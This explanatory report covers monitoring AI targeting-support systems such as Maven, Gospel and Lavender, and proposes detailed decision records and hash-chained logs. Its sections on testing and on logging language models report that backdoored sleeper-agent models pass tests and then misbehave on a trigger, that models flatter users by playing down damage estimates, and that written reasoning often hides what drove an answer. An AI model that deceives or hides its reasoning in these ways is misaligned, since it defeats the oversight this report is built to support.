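# Monitoring AI decision support in military targeting after deployment

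## What do these systems do, and why monitor them in use?

An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and give people recommendations. Armed forces use such systems for maintenance, logistics and wargaming, but this report covers those that help staff decide whom or what to attack. These systems search drone video for vehicles, merge intelligence reports, propose targets and suggest weapons. A person then decides whether to strike. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing data on how such a system performs, and how people use it, after it enters service.

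Computers have supported military decisions for decades. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), the early systems of the 1970s relied on decision trees that experts built by hand. A decision tree always gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can read its rules. Current systems learn statistical patterns from large sets of examples. They handle images and free text far better, but their rules aren't written down, so engineers can't look up where they stop working.

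An AI-DSS differs from an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares how each does harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. If an AI-DSS makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Protecting civilians therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

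The same equipment can serve as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, depending on the mode it is in. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. A monitoring programme therefore has to record how a unit has set up its system and what its operators actually do, however the system was officially classified.

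### Where AI output enters the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the repeated process of setting objectives, finding, approving and striking targets, and assessing the results. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing it. In practice, the phases overlap and militaries return to earlier ones. AI so far has little direct part in setting goals, and Blanchard and Bruun think this use is probably still more aspiration than fact.

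Most of the work falls in the second phase. It starts with detection, when software marks an object in a drone or satellite image. Fusion then combines that mark with other sources, such as an intercepted call and an old report about the same compound, so that several weak hints become one entry on a map. Next comes nomination, when software or an analyst puts forward a person or object as a possible target. Ranking then puts the nominations in order, which determines which ones a busy analyst looks at first and which she never reaches.

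The next steps are choosing a weapon and estimating civilian harm. In 2022 the British Royal Navy demonstrated StormCloud, a network whose software identified objects on the ground and suggested which weapon should strike which target, according to press accounts collected in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how a more advanced system might combine the steps. In their example, analysts ask for targets in their area and get a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each target. One of them, an officer, picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, she asks again, limiting the system to aircraft already on station. It suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and provides a new damage estimate. The officer,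 the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance of escape against the added risk to civilians.

The software produced every figure those three people saw, including the estimate of civilian harm that should restrain them. If the map of civilian buildings is a year old, that estimate can be wrong even when the blast calculation is correct.

During the mission, AI can track a target and update its position. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone location to alert operators when a listed person arrives at a given place. After a strike, AI can contribute to battle damage assessment, the military estimate of what the strike did to its target. If similar image models identify a target and later judge the damage, an error they share may go unnoticed.

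A commander's approval comes late in the targeting process. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reports of Israeli practice that AI-DSS now help identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can displace meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal weight. If they are right, a monitor who watches only the final approval will miss most of the points where errors can enter.

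### Image classifiers, scores and language models

"Military AI" covers programs with little in common. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. Similarly, a method for monitoring one type often does not work for another.

An image classifier used in targeting marks objects in an image, usually with a label and a confidence score. It can miss an object or mark one that isn't there. These errors are comparatively easy to audit if someone keeps the image, because a second analyst can later look at it without the marking and say whether it shows a tank.

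Software that scores people leaves much less to check. The US National Security Agency's Skynet, which the press described in 2015, reportedly analysed metadata from Pakistan's mobile phone network and scored people on their travel, contacts and daily routines, giving high scores to suspected couriers for terrorist groups. A driver or a journalist may have similar contacts and travel patterns to a courier, so the method can flag the wrong person. A reviewer can examine the score, the data behind it, the cut-off that somebody chose and the known cases from which the model learnt, but has no photograph to re-examine. Establishing whether the person really was a courier requires another source of intelligence, and may never be possible. The number of mistakes also grows with the number of people scored. If software scored 2.3 million people and wrongly flagged one in a hundred (an invented rate,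 for illustration), it would flag 23,000 people by mistake.

Language models produce text, such as a digest of forty reports, an answer to a question or a recommended course of action. They can state things that no source contains or omit an important caveat. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list other failures seen in experiments, including a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which in this setting could mean playing down a damage estimate, and a bias towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises. They present these as plausible risks for military systems, not as failures documented in the field. To audit such a model, a reviewer needs the question, the answer, the model version and above all the documents the model drew on, because without them there is nothing to check the answer against.

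Real products mix these types. MetaConstellation, a platform from the American software company Palantir that Ukraine uses, combines image models, software that reads text and an interface for questions in plain English. A target nomination can begin as a mark on a satellite image, gain support from software that reads an intercepted message and reach an officer as a written summary. If the nomination turns out to be wrong, calling it an "AI error" doesn't identify which part of the system failed.

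### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The best documented case is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video. The Maven Smart System grew out of this project. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as a government-owned platform developed by Palantir. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps on one screen, where yellow boxes can mark potential targets and blue boxes can mark no-strike zones.

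The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, described in CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project, dates the corps's first targeting tests to 2020. From 2022 the corps used Maven to pass "points of interest" to Ukraine. A US Central Command official told Bloomberg that Maven helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and stressed that people checked its recommendations.

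Manson says Maven is now in every US combatant command. In an interview in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), she added that US forces were using it against Iran, with Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, alongside the image models. Central Command had confirmed using AI tools there but had not named Maven, so the claim that Maven was used rests on Manson's reporting. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that the Pentagon has made Maven a program of record, which gives it an established place in defence budgeting. An agreement of 1 October 2026 opened it to all Marine Corps commands.

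Maven is also now used for more than targeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and the Marines now file routine situation reports through it. A single reliability figure for all of Maven would therefore mean very little.

Israel's Gospel, or Habsora, marks buildings and other structures as possible targets. Israeli press reports said it was used in the Gaza fighting of May 2021, when it generated recommendations for military intelligence, whose researchers passed targets to the air force. Lavender, which marks people, became public in April 2024 through an investigation by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on Israeli military sources. According to the investigation, Lavender rated Gaza's inhabitants from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to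 belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and reviewers soon gave each name only a cursory look.

The Israel Defense Forces replied in June 2024 that both systems only help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe both accounts but caution that they could not verify either. The dispute is more about what people did with the software's output than how the software computes it, so records of use could settle it, but the source code could not.

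### Why testing before deployment is not enough

In an early test of Maven, analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. These figures still circulate. They go back to "AI Warfare Is Already Here", a feature by Manson that Bloomberg published on 28 February 2024, after the corps had given her a demonstration. The models they describe are now more than two and a half years old, so they don't show how well Maven identifies tanks today.

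Other early figures seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, gives an accuracy of about 80 percent a week after combat trials began. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. The figures may differ partly because they measure different things. The same software can find most of the targets and still be wrong in most of its detections. Suppose there are 100 tanks in a valley and the software finds 60 of them, a detection rate of 60 percent. If it also marks 90 sheds and lorries as tanks, then 90 of its 150 detections are wrong, which is also 60 percent.

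The public must rely mostly on assurances about later performance. In May 2024 Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helps run Maven, claimed that the agency's models matched or exceeded human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. That may well be true, at least for some objects in some places, but outsiders cannot check it because, as Kraus points out, the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years.

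Even a good, recent and public test result would become outdated because of drift, a change in performance that occurs when the inputs, the environment or the system has changed since testing. The snow figure is a simple example. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports a starker one second-hand, in which models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The models also struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A test range can include snow and jungle, but it is unlikely to include every kind of damaged tank found in a war.

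Data can also become outdated while the software stays unchanged. For example, after a headquarters moves out of a building and two families move in, the image model still correctly recognises the building, but the database still lists it as a headquarters.

Opponents have good reason to look for ways to fool the system. They may feed it false sensor signals or corrupt the data it learns from. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Research suggests that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of this kind of tampering, because a sleeper agent is designed to pass.

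The armed forces also change the systems themselves. Maven used Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until Google's contract ended in 2019. Another firm then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Models for satellite images followed, and later the language models. According to Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026), the language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. An upgrade on that scale changes the reviewers' job as much as the software, so a test of the old model with the old workload does not cover the new model and workload.

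Users are the least predictable part of these systems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without checking it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be strongest where a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and time is short. One officer in Manson's book, who used a version of Maven, described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Yet the first special operators to receive Maven, in Somalia in 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. An exercise with rested staff and no lives at stake probably wouldn't have predicted either response.

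People do not necessarily do better without AI. In the early test, trained analysts identified 84 percent of tanks correctly, so they got roughly one in six wrong. A 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that did not use Maven killed ten civilians, and a member of the Maven team later claimed that AI on the drone's video feed would have saved them. Kraus thinks the net effect of such automation on civilian deaths is unclear. That seems right, and it will stay unclear until someone can compare records of strikes that used AI with records of strikes that did not.

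### What monitoring has to observe

An AI-DSS causes harm only when it produces a wrong output and a person acts on it, so monitoring has to cover the software, its users and the effects of the strikes. Monitoring the software involves tracking its inputs, outputs and versions, along with its error rates by type of object and type of terrain. Monitoring users involves tracking what evidence they opened and which outputs they changed or rejected. After a strike, monitoring compares what the target actually was and who was harmed with what the system predicted and its users expected.

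A made-up example shows why none of these is enough alone. A system produces 1,000 nominations a week, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. Then the fighting intensifies, and tired reviewers catch only 50. Now 50 errors get through, but an engineer who monitors only the software would not notice, because its error rate has not changed.

If the reviewers stay as accurate as they were at the start but the software gets worse and makes 200 wrong nominations instead of 100, the reviewers still catch four in five, and 40 errors get through instead of 20. Someone who studies only the strikes will see more bad ones whether the software or the reviewers got worse, and will not know whether to retrain the model or relieve the staff.

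Examining strikes also reveals only some of the errors. If someone investigates afterwards, they may find that a bombed house held no fighters. But when the software overlooks a launcher, or a reviewer rejects a correct nomination, there is no strike damage to assess.

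## What should be recorded for each AI output?

A decision record is the set of linked log entries that show what an AI-DSS received and produced, what people did with the output, and what followed. It has to begin when the software produces the output. A record that begins only when someone approves a strike leaves out every nomination that a reviewer rejected, so nobody can later check whether those rejections were right.

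### Iran Air 655 and the Aegis tapes

A 1988 case, from before machine learning was used in targeting, shows how much such a record can settle. During a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying about 290 people. The ship's combat system, Aegis, combined radar and other sensor data into numbered tracks on the crew's screens and recorded its data on magnetic tape. The crew had to identify aircraft types themselves. The official investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with what the crew remembered in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

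The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. Their report afterwards gave its altitude as 7,800 feet and falling, its speed as 445 knots, and its transponder code as one that Iranian F-14s used. According to the tapes, the aircraft was at 12,950 feet and climbing when the first missile left the ship. Its speed was 385 knots, and it had sent only the kind of code that airliners use, which military aircraft can also send.

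The tapes also helped Fogarty work out where the false code probably came from. When the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, the ship's identification supervisor queried its transponder, a radio that answers coded queries. His equipment listened for answers from one area at a time, which he had to move by hand. He left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered instead, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The supervisor announced an F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the track on the large screen. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor did not find the airliner's flight, partly because the control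 room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone and the flight was late.

The altitude error arose separately. In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console must have shown it climbing. A senior officer passed this on to the captain without looking at the console in front of him. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have called out distances that others took for altitudes, or mixed up the two himself. The air control supervisor remembered a reading of 7,800 feet. The aircraft did pass through that height, but 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the water.

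Without the tapes, the crew's version might well have gone uncorrected. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his account with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted both points.

Investigators could use the tapes to reconstruct which buttons many of the operators had pressed, but they could not extract any data from the display system, so they never learnt what the captain and his two closest advisers had done at their consoles. They relied on memory for what people said to each other inside the ship. One officer had jumped up and told the captain that this was possibly a commercial aircraft, and the captain had raised a hand in reply. On a nearby ship, USS Sides, two men recalled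 identifying the aircraft as a pilgrim flight and telling their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it.

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that this one item was decisive. A recording of the captain's display could have shown whether it ever showed him the correct altitude, though no recording could have shown what he was thinking.

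### The four parts of the record

An AI-DSS needs the same kind of record, but a more detailed one, because the software now does part of the identification that the crew of the Vincennes did themselves. The record has four parts: input (the data), system (the software and its output), people (what staff did) and outcome (what happened afterwards).

Published work directly supports recording some of the fields. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a German defence manufacturer and a research institute, sketches three systems that log the information they give the user and what the user does in response. In one scenario, the software cannot classify a vessel near a submarine as civilian or military. An officer clicks a button to confirm that he has seen the warning. The software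 logs the click, then opens a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected each label. The heat map shows that a whaling harpoon made the vessel look military.

In the white paper, the classifier was given a real photograph of a whaling ship. It gave 28 percent to "training ship", a mostly civilian class, and 20 percent to "patrol boat", a military one. A log that kept only the top label would not have shown how close the score for the military label was.

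In another scenario, a warning blinks over a live image until the officer clicks on it. The white paper treats the logged click as a trace of the officer's awareness, but it is weaker evidence than that because people also click on warnings to dismiss them. The scenarios are also schematic and come partly from a company with an interest in selling such systems, so they show what a designer could log but not how well the logs work in the field.

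Other sources recommend keeping records in more general terms. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) calls for designers to build in auditability from the start, so that it covers developing a target, validating it, attacking it and assessing the result. At a 2026 congressional hearing covered by Military Times, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called on the Pentagon to collect data from operations and check whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. The table names a source where one recommends the field, at least in substance. The fields marked "inferred" are based on the ways these systems and their users can fail.

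| Part | Field | Question it answers | What nobody can learn without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Copies of the source data | What did the software work from? | Whether the data or the model was wrong | Inferred |
| Input | Date of the last check on each source | Was the information current? | Whether an outdated fact drove the output | Inferred |
| Input | Missing sensors or databases | What evidence was unavailable? | Whether "no civilians found" meant that anyone had looked | Inferred |
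| System | Model version, settings and operating mode | Which software produced this? | Whether errors rose after an update | Inferred |
| System | Threshold | How high did a score have to be? | Whether extra nominations came from a lower cut-off | Inferred |
| System | Full output, confidence and alternatives | What did the software produce, and how close was its second choice? | Whether it signalled doubt | HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB |
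| People | Screen contents | What information did the reviewer have? | Whether she ignored a warning or never had one | HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB |
| People | Items opened and confirmed, with times | What did the reviewer call up? | Whether she had opened the evidence before she approved | HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB |
| People | Edits, with reasons | What did staff change? | Whether the software or a person introduced an error | Inferred |
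| People | Dissent | Who objected, and to whom? | Whether the objection reached the approver | Inferred |
| People | Legal advice and the facts behind it | What did the lawyer assess? | Whether the advice rested on the same mistake | Inferred |
| People | Approver | Who decided, and on what authority? | Whether the right person took the decision | Inferred |
| Outcome | Strike or no strike, and weapon | What did people do with the output? | How often outputs lead to force | Inferred |
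| Outcome | Damage, and what the target really was | Was the identification correct? | Whether the system works | Military Times (Feldstein) |
| Outcome | Harm reports | Whom did the strike hurt? | Whether the estimate of civilian harm was right | Inferred |

The record of inputs should include details that seem trivial when the software runs. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which drones mistake civilians for targets because of a pattern in the local clothing, but only from a certain camera angle. Several platoons have similar incidents. Someone could find the cause by comparing them if every platoon had logged the camera angle in the same format.

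The record should have a separate field for the age of the sources, because outdated information can look current. On the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the building was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two, sometime between 2013 and 2016. US military investigators have said that American forces probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon has not released their findings, Military Times reports. The public does not know whether outdated data or AI played any part. A dated list of the sources behind that target would do much to show whether outdated data did.

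The part of the record about people must include more than a name and a time. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the same hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." The record should also show how long a reviewer spent on each item, although time alone is a poor measure of care.

Outcome data are the most likely to go missing, because they often arrive weeks later and from outside the armed forces. Somebody has to be responsible for the database that receives them. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2026 that funding for a data platform on civilian harm had ended.

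### One vehicle nomination from start to finish

In an invented case, a drone films a walled yard at the edge of a town at 09:14. An image classifier marks a lorry with a long steel frame on its back. It scores the lorry 60 percent for "rocket launcher" and 30 percent for "crane lorry", and passes on any label that scores above 50 percent. The record opens then, with an identifier, the video clip, the camera angle, the model version, the threshold and both scores.

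A second program combines the detection with other sources. It works in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so 60 percent becomes odds of 1.5. The program finds an intercepted call nearby about a delivery and multiplies the odds by 1.5. It also finds a database entry that lists the yard as a militia vehicle depot and multiplies the odds by 4. The odds are now 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 = 9, or 90 percent. The program nominates anything above 80 percent, so the lorry goes onto the analysts' list.

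Nobody has checked the depot entry for 19 months, and a well-drilling firm has since rented the yard. Six days ago a technician copied the whole database to a new server, so the software now shows that date beside the entry, after the word "updated". Seeing the date of the last real check takes another click.

At 09:21 an analyst opens the nomination. Her screen shows the picture, the 90 percent figure, a depot symbol and the recent date. She enlarges the picture but does not open the source details. A colleague writes in a chat channel that the frame looks like a drilling rig and that he can see no guards. She replies that the yard is a known depot and forwards the nomination. The legal adviser asks about civilians and receives an estimate that assumes only fighters work at a depot. The commander approves the strike at 09:41, and an aircraft carries it out at 09:52.

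The first battle damage assessment reads "vehicle destroyed". Eleven days later, a local aid group reports that two well drillers died. Investigators speak to the drilling firm, compare photographs and conclude that the lorry was a drilling rig.

If the armed force had recorded only the outcome, the strike would have looked like a success for eleven days and then like an analyst's mistake. With the linked record, investigators can recalculate the score without the depot entry. The odds fall to 2.25, a probability of 69 percent, which is too low for the lorry to reach the list. Investigators can also see that the classifier had no category for drilling rigs, so "crane lorry" was the closest label available. The analyst should have opened the source details, but the saved screen shows that the display gave her a false reason to think they were recent.

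The record also shows that several apparent checks depended on the depot entry. The analyst dismissed her colleague's doubt because of it, and the answer to the lawyer's question about civilians came from it too. Staff can now search for every other open nomination that relies on a database entry nobody has checked for a year. That search could well protect more people than any finding about this analyst.

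The record needs a copy of the database entry as it stood on the morning of the strike, and of the screen as the analyst saw it. A link to the database is not enough, because someone may correct the entry after the strike. An investigator who followed the link would then read "drilling firm" and wonder how anyone could have missed it. Even with both copies, the record cannot show whether the analyst would have changed her mind if she had seen the true date.

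### Keeping the record linked and intact

The drone, the fusion program, the chat channel and the aircraft in this example probably came from different suppliers, so linking their entries takes some ordinary engineering. The measures below are standard practice elsewhere in computing, and their use here is inferred from what a decision record needs.

Every system has to use one identifier for the same nomination. The crew of the Vincennes first reported Flight 655 to other ships as track 4474, but the number later changed to 4131. A few minutes later, an operator called up track 4474 and his console showed an object 110 nautical miles away. Fogarty concluded that no mix-up between tracks had occurred on the data link. But an investigator who searched the logs for only one number would have missed some of Flight 655's records and picked up some of another aircraft's. A safer design never changes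 or reuses an identifier. When software merges two detections, it creates a new identifier and stores the two old ones with it.

The computers' clocks must also agree. On the Vincennes, only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, and Fogarty had to estimate the times of some events. If two computers' clocks differ by 40 seconds, a warning given before an approval can appear after it in the log. Networked machines can correct their clocks automatically, often from satellite signals, but an enemy may jam those signals. Each machine should therefore log when it last synchronised its clock and how large the correction was.

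Append-only storage lets users add entries but not change or delete them. An analyst who finds a mistake adds a correction, and the original stays where it was. Cryptographic hashes make tampering visible. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. The software can chain the entries together by calculating each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

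hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ the previous hash and H the hash function. If someone alters entry 5, hash 5 and every later hash no longer match. A person who controls the whole store could recalculate the entire chain, so a separate organisation should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash.

A hash chain protects entries only after the software writes them. It cannot show that an entry was false when written or that an event was never logged. Physical custody also matters. A courier took the Vincennes tapes to a naval laboratory, where staff signed for them and copied them before extracting the data.

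How long to keep the data should depend on how late evidence about what happened can emerge. In the drilling-yard case, a ten-day limit would have erased the data one day before the aid group's report. For strikes, keeping data for years seems more sensible, and nothing should be deleted while an inquiry is open. Rejected nominations are far more numerous, so a force could keep short entries for all of them and full data for a random sample, chosen before anyone knows which cases will matter. It should also keep every old version of the model, because nobody can repeat a calculation without the version that produced it.

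Communications will sometimes fail, often during the heaviest fighting. When they do, a unit's equipment should store numbered entries locally and send them when the connection returns. If the link is weak, the equipment can send the identifier, model version, approval and latest hash first, since they are small, and the video later. If two headquarters edit the same nomination while cut off from each other, the store should keep both versions.

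The unit needs its own log even if headquarters keeps one. The admiral who agreed to the Vincennes's request to engage had no usable live data link and could not check the ship's information in time. He had the crew's conclusion that the aircraft was an F-14, but not the radar data that contradicted it. Planners also have to decide beforehand what to do if logging stops. A ship under attack will probably have to continue without logging and note the gap, whereas a planned strike on a building can usually wait.

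### Why language models are harder to log

For an image classifier, the saved image and model are usually enough to reproduce the output exactly or very closely. A language model's answer depends on much more, so the log should include the question, the answer, the model version, the source documents, the hidden instructions the developer placed before the question, earlier turns of the conversation, the model's settings and any calls to other software.

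Software often finds the documents by searching a store and gives them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB propose this for a chat assistant that helps an operator apply the rules of engagement, and warn that outdated, biased or incorrect documents could lead to inappropriate suggestions. In their design, the operator can archive each chat for later review. If the archived chat did not include the retrieved rules, a reviewer could not tell whether the assistant had misread the current rule or correctly read an expired one.

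The exact wording of a prompt can affect the output in ways the writer did not intend. Kwik describes a hypothetical targeting assistant that performed well in tests. In the field, officers under pressure wrote urgent-sounding prompts, which led the model to favour speed over accuracy and misidentify civilians as targets. A log that reduced each prompt to "officer requested target analysis" would have omitted the cause. Testers may never find such a fault, because people who know they are in a simulation may write differently.

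A language model may answer the same question differently on a second run because it usually picks each word partly at random from a set of likely ones. Even with the randomness turned off, small rounding differences between machines can change a word, and then the rest of the answer changes too. A reviewer who repeats the question once and gets a sensible reply has therefore not shown that the original was sensible, and needs the saved answer to see what the officer read.

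Repeated runs are still useful for finding causes. Suppose a model wrote the summary in the drilling-yard case. A reviewer could run it 100 times with the depot entry and 100 times without. If it labels the lorry a launcher 85 times in the first set and 30 times in the second, the entry has a large effect on the answers. The reviewer needs the same version of the model that wrote the summary. The armed force may not hold that version if the model runs on a supplier's servers, so the contract has to secure access to it.

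Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning should not replace other records because it may be plausible and still leave out something that changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in about 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 percent. Both models are now old and the questions had nothing to do with targeting, so the percentages may not carry over to military systems, but the same kind of omission is possible there.

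In the drilling-yard case, a model might justify "launcher" by the shape of the frame when the depot entry was the deciding factor. An investigator who trusted that explanation would retrain the image model. The record should keep stated reasons, because people read and act on them, but it should file them as part of the output. Tests that change the input and measure the effect give better evidence of causes. The heat maps in the submarine scenario come from such a test, in which software covers random parts of the image and measures how the score changes.

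A full log records a system's inputs and outputs, but it does not explain the billions of calculations in between. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that small changes in input can produce substantially different outputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation, Military Times reports. An armed force may have to decide that some uses are unsuitable for a system it cannot audit. Assaad and Dorsey go further and consider models ill-suited to military decisions in general if nobody can interrogate their reasoning.

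### Cost, workload and captured logs

Storing the records would probably cost less than making products from several suppliers share identifiers, securing the store for classified data and paying people to find out what targets really were. Manson's account of Maven gives a capacity of 5,000 targets a day. If each record took up 50 megabytes, an assumed figure that allows for images and documents but not hours of video, a year of records would fill about 91 terabytes, which a handful of large hard drives could hold. Armed forces will be tempted to save money on finding out what targets really were, but without that information the rest of the record cannot show whether the system works.

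The burden on operators is a stronger objection. In the reconnaissance white paper, users confirm each step with a click. Suppose an analyst handles 200 nominations in a shift, with six two-second clicks for each. She will spend 40 minutes confirming, and after the first hour she will hardly read what she confirms. On the Vincennes, the captain's main adviser on air defence also had to report the sea and air situation by radio. Fogarty judged that this had weakened the adviser's ability to assess the aircraft independently, and recommended taking the radio work away from him.

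Software should therefore record nearly everything automatically, including the screen, the documents opened, and the times. People should have to type only what software can't observe, mainly why they changed an output or went ahead despite an objection. When there is no time to type, a voice recording or a person with no other duty can capture this instead. The captain of the Vincennes, for example, had posted an officer behind the large screens to keep a timeline. Automatic recording may make people voice fewer doubts, because they know every remark is kept. It is unclear how strong that effect would be among targeting staff.

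An enemy could exploit a captured log. From the drilling-yard record, they would learn that the classifier has no category for drilling rigs, and could disguise launchers as rigs. They could use the thresholds to work out how much deception is enough, and exposing the names of analysts and lawyers could endanger them. A force can reduce these risks by encrypting the log, storing names separately, and deleting data from equipment near the front once a rear store has confirmed receipt. But a central store also attracts hackers, so it may be better to keep the most sensitive inputs in separate places and hold only their identifiers and hashes together.

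These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it. However, an enemy could discover the same weakness even if the force kept no logs, by watching what gets attacked and learning through trial and error that drilling rigs confuse the classifier. Without logs, the force would have no data from which to notice the weakness itself.

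## Does the human check find errors?

An approval in the log proves only that someone with the right account pressed a button. The reviewer may have spent ten minutes comparing images, or may have approved the nomination because the last forty had looked fine, and the log entry would be the same. To learn whether its reviewers catch errors, an armed force has to find out how many wrong nominations reach them and how many of those they stop.

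Reviewers can stop an error only if they notice something that the software missed, often because they have a second source or know the place. Military Times reports that the 2026 congressional hearing on military AI opened with a case from Kirkuk in 2004. A US Army squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. One of them looked back at him in panic, and Ellison told his squad not to shoot. The two men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An analyst watching the car on a drone feed could have studied the video carefully and still approved the target, because she would have seen two armed men but not the panicked look that made Ellison hold fire.

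### Reported checks in Gaza and in the US Army

The best-known claim about review times concerns Lavender, the system that reportedly rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces the central passage of Yuval Abraham's investigation. According to that passage, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

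A check of that kind can catch a woman whom the software has marked by mistake, but not a male teacher who shares a name or a phone with a militant, however careful the reviewer is. It would also have been a large change from earlier practice. Fortune (2024) notes that before the war, Israel allowed such killings only after a thorough assessment had found the target to be a senior Hamas operative. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that an Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye in 2023 that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

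The Israeli military rejects this picture in a reply that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). According to the reply, the Lavender database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. The military says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the military's own further restrictions. It says staff must also assess the expected military advantage and harm to civilians for each target.

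Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, which seems right. In both, a person acts after software has made a first assessment. The military describes what its directives require, while the sources describe what they and their colleagues did, and people don't always follow directives in the first weeks of a war. The 20-second figure is one anonymous person's recollection of his or her own habit, so it shouldn't be treated as an average. The military's reply gives no review times.

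The American evidence is even thinner. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted Maven at first but later changed his mind. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

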